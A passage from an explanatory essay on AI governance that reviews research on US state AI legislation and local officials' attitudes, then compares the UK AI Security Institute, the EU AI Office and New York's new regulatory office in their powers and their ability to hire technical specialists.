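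The earlier study, *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024), did not find this. It examined more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 roll calls on AI bills between 2019 and 2022, and found that legislators on the committee responsible for a consumer protection bill were more likely to vote for it. This finding concerns ordinary legislative committees and individual members, not states that create special AI committees.

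Even this narrower result does not prove that committee work changes minds. Legislators often ask for seats on committees whose subjects they care about. Committee members have also usually helped shape a bill before its final vote, and committees can let bills they dislike die, so the study mostly covers bills that committees wanted to pass. A similar problem would affect the claim about states, because a state whose legislators already want AI laws is more likely to set up an AI committee.

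Party and ideology mattered more than committee membership. In one estimate, Democrats voted for consumer protection bills 99.8% of the time and Republicans 84%. The researchers found no sign that states with more professional legislatures (better-paid members, more staff and longer sessions) introduced more AI bills. But only 27 AI bills became law in the period they covered, too few to rule out a modest effect.

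According to Migineishvili and colleagues, the special committees' reports dwell more on the benefits of AI than the risks, and describe the risks vaguely. The researchers compared the reports with a catalogue of risks drawn from academic research. A catalogue of risks is bound to list more dangers than a state report that also covers farming and transport, so the comparison itself accounts for some of the gap. The committees' membership may explain some of it too. Consumer Reports' *CR AI Policy Tracker* (2024) found that state bills reserved more task force seats for industry than for public interest groups. Washington's advisory bodies were also weighted towards the technology business.

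Most local US officials in two recent surveys wanted AI to be regulated, though many did not feel informed enough to make decisions about it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected officials in 2022 and another 500 in 2023. Across both surveys, 52% said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they did. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%.

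### Bodies that hire specialists

Some governments have put technical knowledge in a permanent office. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Ministers exempted it from the usual civil service pay limits, according to Transformer, and it has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000. That is far below what the leading AI companies pay but enough to attract researchers who want to work in government. The institute tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

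The institute has no legal power over companies, so it relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. It can point out a flaw but cannot order a company to fix it or delay a release. Its influence depends on companies wanting its help and on ministers listening to its findings. One advantage is that a company may show more to a tester than to a regulator that can fine it.

The EU's AI Office has the powers that the British institute lacks. It belongs to the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and provides expertise to national governments, as Chun and colleagues describe. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models, order them to reduce a risk, and take a model off the European market. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's maximum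 fine for a first violation is $1 million.

Hiring has been harder for the AI Office, because it recruits mostly on ordinary EU pay scales. It has partly made up for this by appointing independent specialists, including Bengio, to lead the drafting of its code of practice, which tells developers how they can comply with the act. Most of the leading American developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

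Lawyers also played a large part in the European law. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, is a former judge. He called regulation "an opportunity to express our values", which fairly describes the choices politicians had to make. They deliberately left many technical details vague so specialists could fill them in later.

New York State's new office will both write rules and enforce them. It is part of a department that has experience supervising banks, and it will have to compete with New York City's finance and technology firms to hire people who understand AI.
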